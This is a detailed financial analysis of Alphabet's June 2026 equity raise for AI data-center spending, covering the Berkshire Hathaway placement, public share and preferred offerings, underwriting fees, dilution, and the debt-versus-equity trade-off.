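# Alphabet's $85 Billion Equity Raise of June 2026: Terms, Buyers and Dilution

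## What Alphabet sold and why it needed the money

Alphabet Inc., Google's parent company, sold about $50 billion of new stock in the first week of June 2026 and set up a program to sell up to $40 billion more. It said the money would help pay for artificial intelligence, mainly data centers and the chips and servers inside them. The buyers were Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built, and investors in the public market. Alphabet enlarged the deal a day after announcing it, and the banks handling the sale then bought extra securities, so three different totals are in circulation.

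| Part of the deal ($ billion) | Announced June 1 | Priced June 2 | After the banks' options | Cash received in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sale to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Public sale of Class A and Class C shares | 15 | 18 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| Preferred stock that must convert into shares | 15 | 16.75 | 19.25 | 19.0 |
| Program for selling shares gradually | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
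| **Total** | **80** | **84.75** | **89.95** | **49.5** |

The first three columns of figures show gross proceeds, the money buyers pay before bank fees and expenses. The last column shows what Alphabet received after those costs.

Alphabet (2026) announced an $80 billion raise on Monday, June 1. Investors then ordered more of the public offerings than was on sale, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). On June 2 Alphabet (2026) increased the sale of ordinary shares by $3 billion and the sale of preferred stock by $1.75 billion, bringing the total to $84.75 billion (18 + 16.75 + 40 + 10). The banks also used in full their right to buy more at the same price, which added $2.7 billion of ordinary shares and $2.5 billion of preferred stock and brought the total to $89.95 billion. *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), by Alphabet's law firm Cleary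 Gottlieb, rounds this to $90 billion. The public share sale and the Berkshire purchase closed on June 4, and the preferred stock sale closed on June 5.

The $40 billion line is an at-the-market program, which lets Alphabet sell new shares through banks, a little at a time, at current market prices. Unlike the other proceeds, this money is meant mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. Alphabet signed the agreement on June 1 but has no obligation to sell anything under it, and had sold nothing by June 30, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator. The rest of the deal brought in $49.5 billion in June. Alphabet spent $1.0 billion of that on capped calls, option contracts meant to offset part of the preferred stock's effect on existing shareholders, and kept about $48.5 billion.

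### Share classes, dilution and ways of selling stock

Alphabet has three classes of stock. Class A shares (GOOGL) carry one vote each, Class C shares (GOOG) carry none, and Class B shares, which do not trade, carry ten. All three otherwise give holders the same rights, including to dividends. In mid-July 2026 there were 5,868 million Class A shares, 835 million Class B and 5,527 million Class C, so Class B made up about 7% of the shares and 59% of the votes. The June deal involved only Class A and Class C, in roughly equal amounts.

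Dilution is the fall in an existing shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. If a company with N shares issues n more, someone who holds h shares and buys none of the new ones goes from owning h/N of the company to h/(N + n), so their stake shrinks by the fraction n/(N + n). For example, if a company with 100 shares issues 5 more, a holder of 10 shares goes from owning 10% to about 9.5%, so their stake shrinks by 5/105, or about 4.8%.

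Existing shareholders don't necessarily lose money when their percentage of a company shrinks. If the buyers of the new shares paid a fair price, their cash makes the company worth more by the amount they paid, so an existing holder's smaller stake is worth as much as before. Existing shareholders lose if the company sells the new shares too cheaply or puts the money into projects that earn too little. Most disagreement about Alphabet's deal would probably concern those two conditions.

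The public part of the deal was an underwritten offering, in which banks commit to buy the securities from the company and resell them to investors. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley led the group. The banks first sell to investors at a fixed price, called the public offering price, and earn their fee by paying the company slightly less. This arrangement appeals to the company because it offers certainty, since the banks bear most of the risk of investors losing interest after the agreement is signed.

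Underwriters usually also get an over-allotment option, the right to buy up to a set number of extra securities from the company at the offering price less their fee. They sell the extra shares to investors at the outset, before they own them. If the market price then rises, the banks use the option to get the shares they owe. If it falls below the offering price, they can buy the shares in the market instead, which helps support the price. Alphabet's banks had 30 days to buy up to 15% more ordinary shares, and they had used the full option by June 4, two days after pricing.

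Berkshire bought through a private placement, in which a company sells unregistered shares directly to one or a few buyers at a negotiated price, without marketing them to the public.

The remaining piece, mandatory convertible preferred stock, pays a fixed dividend and converts into ordinary shares on a set date, which Alphabet expects to be May 15, 2029. The public bought it in $50 units called depositary shares. Until conversion it somewhat resembles a bond, but on that date Alphabet will deliver shares instead of repaying the $50 in cash.

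### Where the money was going

Alphabet's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, rose from about $31 billion in 2022 to about $91 billion in 2025. At the time of the deal, Alphabet planned to spend $180–190 billion in 2026, and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in the June presentation to expect a significant further increase in 2027.

Alphabet generated $174 billion of operating cash flow, the cash left after running costs but before capital expenditure, in the twelve months to March 2026. At the end of March it held $127 billion in cash and marketable securities and owed $81 billion. Bond sales of about $20 billion after that brought its debt to just over $100 billion.

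If operating cash flow had merely held steady, the 2026 plan would have exceeded it by $6–16 billion, much less than Alphabet set out to raise. The rest of the need came from other spending. In the first half of 2026, operating cash flow was $84.9 billion and capital expenditure was $80.6 billion, so the current business was just about paying for the data centers. But Alphabet also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets, chiefly on the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes that do not trade on a public market. Payments connected with employees' stock awards took another $12.1 billion, and dividends took $5.2 billion. In total, Alphabet spent about $69 billion more in six months than its businesses brought in, without buying back any shares.

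Money is fungible, so the June cash shouldn't be matched to any one of these items. But the cost of AI data centers outgrew Alphabet's cash flow soon after the stock sale, so the usual explanation, that Alphabet sold stock because this had already happened, was more a forecast than a description in June.

In July Alphabet raised its 2026 capital expenditure plan to $195–205 billion, with around 60% for servers and the rest for data centers and networking equipment (S&P Global, 2026). The midpoint rose by $15 billion, almost a third of the cash Alphabet had received in June. In the results Alphabet published on October 28, capital expenditure rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, which was more than all the cash it had received from investors in June (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite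 $26.2bn profit*).

Operating cash flow in that quarter was $42.3 billion, down 13% from a year earlier. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion, and it had also been negative in the second quarter. Data center spending accounts for only part of the change. Rijo attributes much of the fall in operating cash flow to working capital, the money tied up in items such as unpaid customer bills and inventory. Inventory had grown from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion. Alphabet has not explained the increase, but it had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, which requires holding inventory.

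To meet its 2026 plan, Alphabet still had to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stayed near its third-quarter level, Alphabet would fall $21–31 billion short. Even if spending only held at the fourth-quarter pace through 2027, it would total about $250–290 billion that year, compared with the roughly $180 billion Alphabet's businesses generated in the twelve months to September. This extrapolation is crude, and customers' payments for the new capacity should increase what the businesses generate, but it gives a rough idea of the gap Alphabet had to plan for.

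### Selling stock or borrowing

A company that needs outside money can borrow it or sell stock. It must repay lenders and give them a fixed return. It promises new shareholders neither, but they own part of whatever it earns from then on.

Management said it used both to keep its funding balanced. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, told investors that Alphabet aimed to maintain one of the strongest balance sheets in the world, with ample liquidity, several sources of funding and "prudent leverage", meaning moderate debt. Ashkenazi called the sale a "proactive move", and Pichai described a strong balance sheet as a strategic advantage in itself. Ashkenazi and Pichai also stressed demand. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, had a $462 billion backlog of signed but undelivered business, and management expected to book just over half of it as revenue within 24 months.

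The backlog is a good reason to build data centers but is less relevant to how to pay for them. If anything, it helps the case for debt, because lenders like contracted revenue. Management said little about the choice between debt and equity. Neither executive named a maximum level of debt for Alphabet or compared the cost of debt with the cost of equity.

There is a serious case, based mostly on Alphabet's own figures, that the company should have borrowed the whole $50 billion. At the end of March it had more cash and securities than debt. Its debt of just over $100 billion equaled about seven months of operating cash flow, and another $50 billion would have raised that to between ten and eleven months. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, the extra borrowing would have cost $2.5 billion a year, compared with operating income of $40.8 billion in the second quarter alone. Interest, unlike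 dividends, also generally reduces a company's taxable income.

The preferred stock looks especially expensive on this view. It pays 6.25% a year, while the Alphabet notes listed on Nasdaq pay between 2.375% and 6.125%, and the 6.125% note is not due until 2126. The comparison is imperfect because the notes are in several currencies and Alphabet has to repay them in cash, whereas it will settle the preferred stock in shares. Even so, the dividend is a substantial price for avoiding a loan that Alphabet could easily have obtained.

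Selling stock also gives the buyers a share of future profits. If management is right that AI investment will pay off well, borrowing would have left the whole gain, after interest, with existing shareholders. For this reason, corporate finance textbooks describe a "pecking order" in which companies use their own cash first, borrow next and sell stock last. Investors know about this order and may take a stock sale as a sign that managers think the share price is high.

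Alphabet was already borrowing quickly. Its long-term debt more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026. It had sold bonds in six currencies within a year, which suggests it was trying not to rely too heavily on any one group of lenders.

In my reading of the accounts, the amount Alphabet had promised to pay but did not record as debt is more important.

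At the end of June, Alphabet had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. It had also signed leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun and will cost $85.2 billion, and had guaranteed up to $51.4 billion in payments for other companies' data centers and power supply. Much of the money in the purchase commitments is also counted in the spending plan, so the two should not be added together, but the commitments make the plan hard to cut. A company that can cancel its investments when business turns down can afford a lot of debt, and Alphabet has given up much of that flexibility. By October the commitments had reached $1.08 trillion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). If the two totals count the same things, the commitments grew by a third in one quarter.

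Selling stock suits a risky investment like the data centers. If they earn less than Alphabet hopes, the new shareholders share in the shortfall and cannot demand repayment. Alphabet warned in the 10-Q that its investments might not bring an adequate return.

The balance sheet after the deal can support either the view that Alphabet needed the money or the view that it didn't. Alphabet held $242 billion in cash and marketable securities on June 30, almost twice as much as at the end of March, which makes the stock sale look unnecessary. But its marketable securities had grown by $90 billion since December, and Alphabet had bought only about $10 billion of them, net. The rest of the growth must reflect higher prices for stakes it already held, or stakes that had become tradable. Such holdings can fall in value just when a company needs them, and profits from selling them are normally taxed.

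Alphabet had alternatives to selling stock in June 2026, so the better argument for the sale is that it saved borrowing capacity for later. Alphabet used some of that capacity in the third quarter, when it issued $28.7 billion of new notes. It also sold $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter, presumably through the at-the-market program. Over the first nine months of 2026, it raised about $85 billion in debt and $62 billion in stock. Whether the June sale was worthwhile depends on how long capital expenditure stays above operating cash flow. If the gap closes in 2027, Alphabet will have given up part of its future profits for extra borrowing capacity that it turned out not to need.

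### Was it the largest stock sale ever?

On June 3, Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, called the deal the largest equity offering in history, well ahead of the record Petrobras set in 2010. Alphabet had not received any of the money by then, and $40 billion of the $85 billion was the program under which it had sold nothing.

Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, sold about $70 billion of stock. Alphabet's deal is larger only if the full program is counted, which brings it to $84.75 billion or $90 billion. Alphabet sold $49.95 billion of securities in June outside the program, and adding the $12.4 billion of shares from the third quarter brings the total to about $62 billion, so Petrobras keeps the record on either of those counts.

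Even without the program, Alphabet's June sales raised considerably more cash from investors than the Petrobras sale in 2010. The Brazilian government took more than half of the Petrobras shares and in effect paid for them with rights to oil reserves, so less than $35 billion of that sale was new money from investors. Adjusting for inflation favors Petrobras. US consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the Petrobras total is worth around $105 billion in 2026 dollars, more than Alphabet's deal however that deal is counted. Alphabet's raise is therefore the largest ever by announced total before adjusting for inflation, and larger than the Petrobras sale by cash raised from investors.

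The raise was a clearer break from Alphabet's own past practice. Google's last sizeable sale of new stock for cash appears to have been in 2006, when it sold about $2 billion of Class A shares. As recently as the first half of 2025, Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares.

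## Berkshire Hathaway's $10 billion purchase

Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $10 billion of new Alphabet stock on June 1, 2026, a day before the banks set the price of the public offering. Through an affiliate, it bought 14,212,035 Class A shares at about $351.81 each and 14,359,656 Class C shares at about $348.20 each, or $5 billion of each class. These figures come from Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), which sets out the terms of the public offering. Goldman Sachs was the placement agent, meaning it arranged the sale but did not buy the shares itself.

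The purchase closed on June 4 alongside the public share sale. Neither deal depended on the other, so weak public demand would not by itself have released Berkshire from its commitment to buy.

### What came with the shares

Berkshire received ordinary Class A and Class C stock, as its law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) confirmed. The shares carried the same dividends and votes as anyone else's but were unregistered. US law generally forbids reselling such shares to the public until the company registers the resale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or an exemption applies. The usual exemption, Rule 144, lets an outside investor in a company like Alphabet resell after six months. For Berkshire, that period ended on December 4, 2026.

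Registration rights can shorten the wait by obliging the company to register the holder's shares for resale, after which the holder can sell them to anyone. Such agreements often also let the holder add its shares to an offering the company is already making. Alphabet promised Berkshire "certain registration rights", a phrase that leaves the timing open. If Berkshire uses them, Alphabet will receive no money and issue no new shares, so the rights do not dilute anyone. They do make the shares worth more to the buyer, since an investor who can sell soon needs less of a discount than one who has to wait.

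Alphabet mentioned no other special right, such as a board seat or a veto, and no minimum holding period in its June 1 announcement or in the summary of the purchase at the front of the prospectus. The full purchase agreement may still contain such terms, since summaries can omit them and buyers in private placements often accept limits on resale. A board seat would be surprising, though, because half of the shares Berkshire bought carry no votes and the other half carry about 0.1% of the votes in Alphabet.

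### How good was the price?

Goldman Sachs called Berkshire the weekend before the announcement, and its chief executive, Greg Abel, quickly approved the purchase, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman's Weekend Call to Berkshire Spurs an $80 Billion Deal* (2026). Both of Berkshire's prices were final by the time Alphabet announced the deal on Monday.

Alphabet's announcement gave no formula for the purchase prices. The best evidence is a Reuters report that Abel in September took credit for buying at a 6.5% discount to Alphabet's stock price. That discount implies a market price of about $376 for Class A and $372 for Class C, presumably the closing prices on either the Friday or the Monday just before the announcement.

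Dividing $10 billion by the 28,571,691 shares gives an average of $350.00, so the two sides may also have used a simpler rule: agree on a round number and split it between the classes. The 6.5% discount would then be a result of that price. This is only a guess from the arithmetic.

| | Class A | Class C | Berkshire's price compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price implied by Abel's 6.5% | about $376 | about $372 | 6.5% lower |
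| Closing price on June 2 | $361.85 | $358.39 | 2.8% lower |
| Public offering price, set June 2 | $355.20 | $351.80 | 1.0% lower |
| Alphabet's receipts per public share, after bank fees | $351.74 | $348.38 | almost equal |
| **Berkshire's price, announced June 1** | **$351.81** | **$348.20** | |

Berkshire's 6.5% discount was worth about $700 million at the implied market price, but only about $290 million by the close on June 2, because the stock had fallen nearly 4%. If it had fallen another 3%, Berkshire would have paid more than the market price. Berkshire had committed to a fixed price before other investors knew that Alphabet planned to sell $80 billion of stock, and news of a large stock sale usually lowers a company's share price. Part of the discount compensated Berkshire for that risk. Public investors bought a day later, at a discount to a price that already reflected the news.

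It is fairer to compare Berkshire's price with the public offering prices, at which its shares would have cost about $10.1 billion. By that measure, Berkshire saved roughly $100 million, or 1%.

Alphabet gave up even less, because it paid the banks a fee of about 1% on the shares it sold to the public. Berkshire paid 7 cents more per Class A share and 18 cents less per Class C share than Alphabet received from the public sale after that fee. Over the whole purchase, Berkshire paid about $1.5 million less, not counting anything Alphabet paid Goldman Sachs to arrange it.

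Berkshire's price came first, so it cannot have been based on the public offering price. The public offering prices for both share classes were 1.84% below that day's closing prices, which suggests that the banks applied a single percentage to both. They could have chosen that percentage with Berkshire's price in mind, but there is no evidence that they did.

### Berkshire's stake and its reasons

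Berkshire was already a large Alphabet shareholder. The stake first appeared in November 2025, in the quarterly filing where big US investment managers must list most of their US stock holdings. Berkshire held 17.85 million shares worth $4.3 billion at the end of that September, Reuters reported in *Berkshire reveals new $4.3 billion Alphabet stake, sells more Apple* (2025).

The stake more than tripled over the next six months, to 57.8 million shares at the end of March 2026. By June 30 it had reached nearly 106 million shares, worth about $37.8 billion (Stempel, 2026, *Alphabet becomes Berkshire Hathaway's third-largest investment*). Only Berkshire's holdings in Apple and American Express were worth more. The stake was just under 1% of Alphabet. Berkshire may have bought or sold shares since then.

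Berkshire added roughly 48 million Alphabet shares in the second quarter, 28.6 million of them through the private placement. Berkshire must have acquired the other 19 to 20 million elsewhere, presumably on the open market. Those shares were worth about $7 billion at the end of June, and Barchart (2026) arrived at the same estimate. Berkshire had also spent an estimated $10 billion to $11 billion on Alphabet shares in the first quarter, according to the Miami Herald's *Warren Buffett's successor Greg Abel makes another $10 billion bet*. The private placement supplied about 27% of the Alphabet shares Berkshire held at the end of June.

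Berkshire could easily afford the purchase. Its cash fell from nearly $400 billion at the end of March to $365.5 billion at the end of June (Funk, 2026, *Berkshire Hathaway finally spends massive cash pile, buying $10 billion in Alphabet*). The $10 billion was about 2.5% of the cash it held at the end of March.

Press accounts differ on whose idea the investment was. Bloomberg Law and the Miami Herald credited the June purchase to Abel, who became chief executive in January. In July Buffett, who is still chairman, told CNBC "I initiated it", but said of Abel, "he is the decider", according to Quartz (2026). The accounts are consistent if Buffett meant the original stake. Reuters reported in September that Buffett started the position in 2025 and that Abel claimed credit for the terms of the new investment. Both men authorized the extra $10 billion, according to Carrier Management (2026).

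Abel said Berkshire invested because Alphabet is a "significant player" in AI. He also said that Berkshire can see how its own companies use AI and what they gain from it, and that this had increased its interest, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Berkshire owns insurers, utilities, a railroad and many manufacturers, which gives it an unusually wide view of how businesses use the technology. But even if AI is useful to a railroad, Alphabet may not earn a good return on its data centers, since competition could pass most of the benefit to customers. Abel also expects AI to help Berkshire's energy business, so Berkshire could profit from the construction boom in more than one way.

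Buffett was less enthusiastic. He told CNBC that Berkshire should look for businesses that will earn high returns on capital for a long time, but ranked Alphabet below "at least four or five other businesses that we own". He also said that the "real question" about Google and its competitors was the hundreds of billions of dollars they were spending. Fortune (2026) presented this spending as the reason Buffett had come to favor technology stocks. Quartz interpreted the same remarks as a concern, which fits his words much better. Companies that must keep spending heavily find it harder to earn high returns on capital, and Buffett pointed out that software companies didn't have this problem in the past.

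### Reassurance or a discount

One explanation for Berkshire's role is that the presence of a famous long-term investor made others more willing to buy. Bloomberg Law described Berkshire as an anchor investor, one that commits to a large purchase before a sale opens so that other buyers can see the sale has support. Alphabet advertised the commitment by naming Berkshire in the subheading of its announcement and noting that Berkshire had been building its position since the third quarter of 2025.

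Heavy demand led Alphabet to enlarge the public offerings the next day. Berkshire's name may have helped, but demand would probably have looked similar if investors had simply wanted Alphabet stock. Berkshire's support was already partly known because its holding had been public for more than six months. The new information was that Berkshire would invest another $10 billion after hearing about the sale, at a price about 45% above the September 2025 value of its first disclosed shares.

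Any buyer of that size would have provided some of the same help. Berkshire took a quarter of the $40 billion in stock that Alphabet initially planned to sell immediately, which left less for other investors to buy, regardless of what they thought of Buffett or Abel.

Berkshire clearly wanted Alphabet stock even without a special price. It acquired some $7 billion of shares outside the deal in the same quarter, presumably at market prices, although its filings do not give the purchase dates and some may have come earlier in the quarter at lower prices. Abel's emphasis on the 6.5% discount gives some support to the other explanation, that Berkshire saw a chance to buy cheaply, but the discount does not explain the purchases outside the deal.

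The terms were also modest by Berkshire's standards. Semafor called the deal unusual for a company that has reserved its largest investments for takeovers and lucrative rescues of troubled firms. In 2008 Berkshire invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs and received preferred stock paying 10% a year, plus warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. In 2019 it invested $10 billion in the oil company Occidental Petroleum and received preferred stock paying 8% a year, plus warrants. Berkshire took ordinary shares in the Alphabet deal, even though Alphabet was selling preferred stock with a 6.25% dividend to the public that same week. Alphabet could have raised the money elsewhere, so Berkshire had little power to demand better terms.

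The discount therefore seems to have been a minor reason for Berkshire's purchase. The reassurance cost Alphabet very little, because the company received about as much per share from Berkshire as from the public. Alphabet also had a quarter of the initial sale agreed before it approached other investors. How much Berkshire's name added to demand is unknown.

### Berkshire's gain so far

Berkshire paid an average of $350 a share, so each $10 move in Alphabet's stock changes the value of the purchase by about $286 million. At the June 2 close, two days before it received the shares, Berkshire had a paper gain of about $290 million. At the end of June, its holdings were worth an average of about $357 a share, a gain of roughly $200 million, or 2%.

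In mid-August Barchart valued Berkshire's whole Alphabet stake at $36.6 billion. If that figure reflects prices at the time, Berkshire's shares were worth about $345 each on average, and the June purchase was down somewhat over $100 million. That loss excludes dividends and is small for a $10 billion holding in a stock that can move 4% in a day or two.

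## The $20.7 billion stock sale to public investors

Alphabet sold 29,278,642 Class A shares and the same number of Class C shares to the public in June 2026 for $20.7 billion, including $2.7 billion of shares that the banks bought through their over-allotment option. It announced the sale on Monday, June 1, set the price after the market closed on Tuesday and delivered the shares on Thursday.

### One day of marketing

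Alphabet's sale was a follow-on offering, meaning a sale by a company whose shares already trade. Investors in such a sale have years of financial reports and a market price to go by, so the banks can work much faster than in a first-time stock sale, when a company usually spends a week or more presenting itself to investors. Alphabet also used a shelf registration, a general SEC filing that lets a company sell securities when it chooses. It dated the main prospectus June 1 and the final terms June 2.

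Taking orders quickly helps the seller because the stock has less time to fall before the banks set the price.

While marketing the shares, the banks collected orders, which investors can usually change or withdraw until the price is set. When orders exceed the shares on offer, a company can ask for a higher price or sell more shares. Alphabet at least sold more shares. It had proposed to sell $15 billion of ordinary shares (Alphabet, 2026), and it added $3 billion, or 20%. It might have got a slightly better price by keeping to the original size, but even cutting the discount by a full percentage point on $15 billion of stock is worth only about $150 million, far less than the spending Alphabet had to cover.

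### Pricing the two classes together

The public offering prices were $355.1982 for Class A and $351.8018 for Class C. Despite the four decimal places, they add up to exactly $707.00.

The banks seem to have set a combined price of $707 for one Class A and one Class C share, then used it to calculate each class's price and the number of shares to sell. On June 2 Class A closed at $361.85 and Class C at $358.39, or $720.24 together. The combined price was 98.162% of that total, and multiplying each closing price by the same percentage gives the two offering prices, which is why both classes sold at a 1.84% discount. Dividing $18 billion by $707 gives 25,459,688.8, and Alphabet offered 25,459,689 shares of each class. The banks had an option to buy another 15%, or 3,818,953 shares of each class.

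The pair price is also exactly 1% above $700, which is very close to what Berkshire paid for one share of each class. This could easily be a coincidence.

| | One share of each class | Whole sale, including the option |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the June 2 close | $720.24 | $21.09 billion |
| Discount to investors | $13.24 | $388 million |
| **Price investors paid** | **$707.00** | **$20.70 billion** |
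| Bank fees | $6.88 | $201 million |
| Alphabet's receipts before other expenses | $700.12 | $20.50 billion |

The bank fees came to 0.97% of the price. They would have been $175 million if the banks had not used their option. Alphabet expected legal, printing and other expenses of about $5 million.

### Was this a cheap way to sell stock?

Together, the discount and the fees cost Alphabet $589 million, or 2.8% of the shares' value at the June 2 close. That is low by historical standards. Simona Mola and Tim Loughran, in *Discounting and Clustering in Seasoned Equity Offering Prices* (2004), found that the discount alone averaged 3% of the previous close in US follow-on offerings between 1986 and 1999.

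Two later sales are closer to Alphabet's in size. In September 2012 the US Treasury sold shares in AIG, an insurer it had rescued in the financial crisis, at a discount of roughly 2%. The sale was $18 billion plus a 15% option, which brought the total to $20.7 billion, the same as Alphabet's. In October 2024 Boeing sold about $18.5 billion of ordinary shares, along with mandatory convertible preferred stock, at a discount of roughly 5%.

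Boeing was losing money and its factory workers were on strike when it increased its share count by about a fifth, and the Treasury sold more than a third of AIG. Alphabet's 58.6 million new shares, by contrast, were only about 0.5% of the 12.1 billion it already had. Investors should need less of a discount to absorb such a small addition to a heavily traded stock, and by that standard a 1.84% discount doesn't look especially low. But investors also knew that Alphabet was selling preferred stock the same week and might later sell up to $40 billion worth of additional shares, which was a reason to hold out for a lower price.

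Alphabet also paid a low fee, at about a third of the rate typical of large offerings in the early 1990s. *The Costs of Raising Capital* (Inmoo Lee and colleagues, 1996) found that banks then charged about 3% on US follow-on offerings of $500 million or more. Percentage fees shrink as offerings grow, because selling $20 billion of stock does not take 40 times as much work as selling $500 million, so the low rate does not show that Alphabet bargained unusually hard.

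The same week, Alphabet agreed to pay banks at most 0.5% on shares sold through its at-the-market program, in which they look for buyers but do not commit to buying any shares themselves. The extra half a percentage point in the public offering, about $100 million, is a rough estimate of what Alphabet paid for the banks' commitment and for their effort in selling so much stock at once.

Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, calls the deal the largest US follow-on offering in history in *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*, citing the data company LSEG. That claim covers the ordinary shares and the preferred stock combined. The ordinary shares by themselves only matched the AIG sale, before adjusting for inflation.

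### The banks and their commitments

Thirty-one banks signed the underwriting agreement. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley each underwrote 15% of the $18 billion sale.

| Banks | Share of the sale, each | Commitment, each |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley | 15% | $2.7 billion |
| Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Wells Fargo | 5% | $900 million |
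| Barclays, BNP Paribas, BTIG, Crédit Agricole, Mizuho, RBC, Société Générale, TD | 2.75% | $495 million |
| Academy, BBVA, Commerzbank, ING, MUFG, Santander, Scotiabank | 1% | $180 million |
| Eight smaller US firms | 0.125% | $22.5 million |

The commitments were several, meaning that each bank promised to buy only its own part, but the group had to buy all of the $18 billion or none of it. If the banks split the fees in proportion to their commitments, each of the three leaders earned about $30 million, though lead banks often take more.

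The banks took less risk than these figures suggest, because they signed the agreement only after taking orders from investors. They never had to buy $18 billion of stock before finding buyers for it. Their main risk over the next two days was that a buyer might fail to pay. In a bought deal, by contrast, a bank buys the shares before finding investors. It then bears the risk that the price will fall, and usually demands a larger discount in return.

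The fees on the ordinary shares were only part of what the banks could earn from Alphabet that week. Some also worked on the preferred stock and the at-the-market program, and some sold Alphabet the capped calls.

### Selling more shares than they had bought

Alphabet allowed the banks to use their option only to cover sales beyond the 25.5 million shares of each class they had agreed to buy on June 2. The banks used the option in full, which implies that they sold investors about 29.3 million shares of each class. That left them short 3,818,953 shares of each class, for which investors were paying $2.7 billion in total.

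The option let the banks buy those shares at $700.12 a pair. If the market price had risen to $750, buying in the market would have cost them $43 a pair more than investors had paid, a loss of about $164 million. The option protected them from that loss and let them earn their normal fee of $6.88 a pair, or $26 million. If the price had fallen to $690, they could have left the option unused and bought in the market, making $17 a pair, or about $65 million. Alphabet would then have received $2.7 billion less and issued 7.6 million fewer shares.

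The break-even price was $700.12, 2.8% below the June 2 close. If the stock had traded between that price and $707, it would have been below what investors had just paid, but the option would still have been the cheaper way to get shares.

Banks can also sell more shares than their option covers. Alphabet's prospectus calls this a naked short position, and the banks can close it only by buying shares in the market. They are more likely to take one when they expect the price to weaken after the sale, because it commits them to buying when others may be selling. If the price rises instead, they lose money. The lead banks may also impose a penalty bid, taking back part of a bank's fee if they have to repurchase shares its customers sold. This gives each bank a reason to sell shares to investors who will keep them. Whether the banks used either tool in Alphabet's sale is not public.

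The full use of the option is good evidence that investors were willing to buy at least $20.7 billion of ordinary shares, 38% more than Alphabet had first offered, at $707 a pair.

It is weak evidence of how much more they would have bought. Banks routinely over-sell by the full amount of the option, even when demand is ordinary, and then use all of it if the price holds up. Alphabet's stock price also had some unusual support. The banks that sold the capped calls expected to hedge them with trades linked to Alphabet's shares around the time of pricing, and Alphabet warned that this could raise the stock price or limit a fall.

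The banks used their 30-day option after about two days. They may simply have wanted to avoid borrowing stock, since they had to deliver the extra shares on June 4. The timing could also mean they did not think a large fall in the stock was likely enough to be worth waiting for, because waiting would have let them buy the shares for less if the price fell during June.

### The lock-up

Investors who buy in an offering do not want the company or its managers to sell more stock soon afterward, so Alphabet, its directors and its executive officers agreed to a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. It ran from June 2 until Alphabet announced its second-quarter earnings or until August 1, 60 days later, whichever came first. By July 23, TNW was reporting a higher spending plan and 82% growth at Google Cloud from the second-quarter results, so the lock-up lasted about seven weeks. Lock-ups of 60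 to 90 days are common in follow-on offerings.

The ban covered selling, pledging and hedging shares. Without the hedging rule, an executive could have kept the shares while using options to pass the risk of a price fall to someone else. Goldman Sachs could waive the restrictions without asking the other banks.

The lock-up's most important effect on Alphabet was to delay the at-the-market program. Alphabet could file the paperwork for the program during the lock-up but could not sell shares through it. The rest of the June deal was exempt, as were stock awards to employees. Alphabet could also issue up to 5% of its outstanding shares to pay for acquisitions. For either class, 5% was worth roughly $100 billion, about five times the public offering. The lock-up would therefore have done little to protect investors if Alphabet had wanted to buy a large company with stock, though nothing suggests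 that it planned to.

The lock-up on insiders mattered mainly because it covered Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who both sit on the board. In April they held about 89% of the Class B shares and 53% of the votes. Insiders could still give shares away if the recipients accepted the same restrictions. They could also keep selling under trading plans they had already set up and disclosed to Goldman Sachs. Such plans schedule sales in advance so that insiders cannot time them using private information.

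### How strong was demand?

Alphabet did not give a total for the orders it received. Google wrote only that the public offerings were oversubscribed, meaning that orders exceeded the stock on offer by an unspecified amount, and Pichai made a similar statement on X, according to TNW. Neither distinguished between the ordinary shares and the preferred stock, which attract different buyers, so demand for the two may have differed. Alphabet enlarged the ordinary share sale by 20% and the preferred stock sale by about 12%, which is weak evidence that the extra demand was greater for the ordinary shares.

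Alphabet's next large bond sale suggests that an order total for the June stock sale, had one been available, would have needed some skepticism. In August investors placed about $115 billion of orders for up to $25 billion of bonds, or 4.6 times the amount on offer, according to people familiar with the sale cited in *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The new bonds paid up to 0.4 percentage points more, relative to government bonds, than Alphabet's existing ones. A generous price often attracts large orders, and investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more than they want.

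The terms are probably better evidence of demand. Alphabet sold 38% more stock than it had first proposed, after a single day of marketing and at a smaller discount than the historical average, which suggests that demand was more than sufficient. It is harder to say why investors wanted the shares. Reuters attributed the larger offering to interest in technology companies expanding their AI infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). That is plausible, but a fund that already wanted to own Alphabet for another reason, such as its advertising business, would also have been glad to buy a large block at 1.84% below the market price.

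### Who bought the shares

Alphabet's prospectus names the banks that first bought the shares, but not the investors who bought from them. In a stock offering, the company and its banks decide how many shares each investor gets, and they generally keep the list private. In most large follow-on offerings, mutual funds, pension funds, hedge funds and other institutions buy most of the stock, and individuals buy a smaller part through brokers. Alphabet's sale was probably similar, but the company has not published a breakdown.

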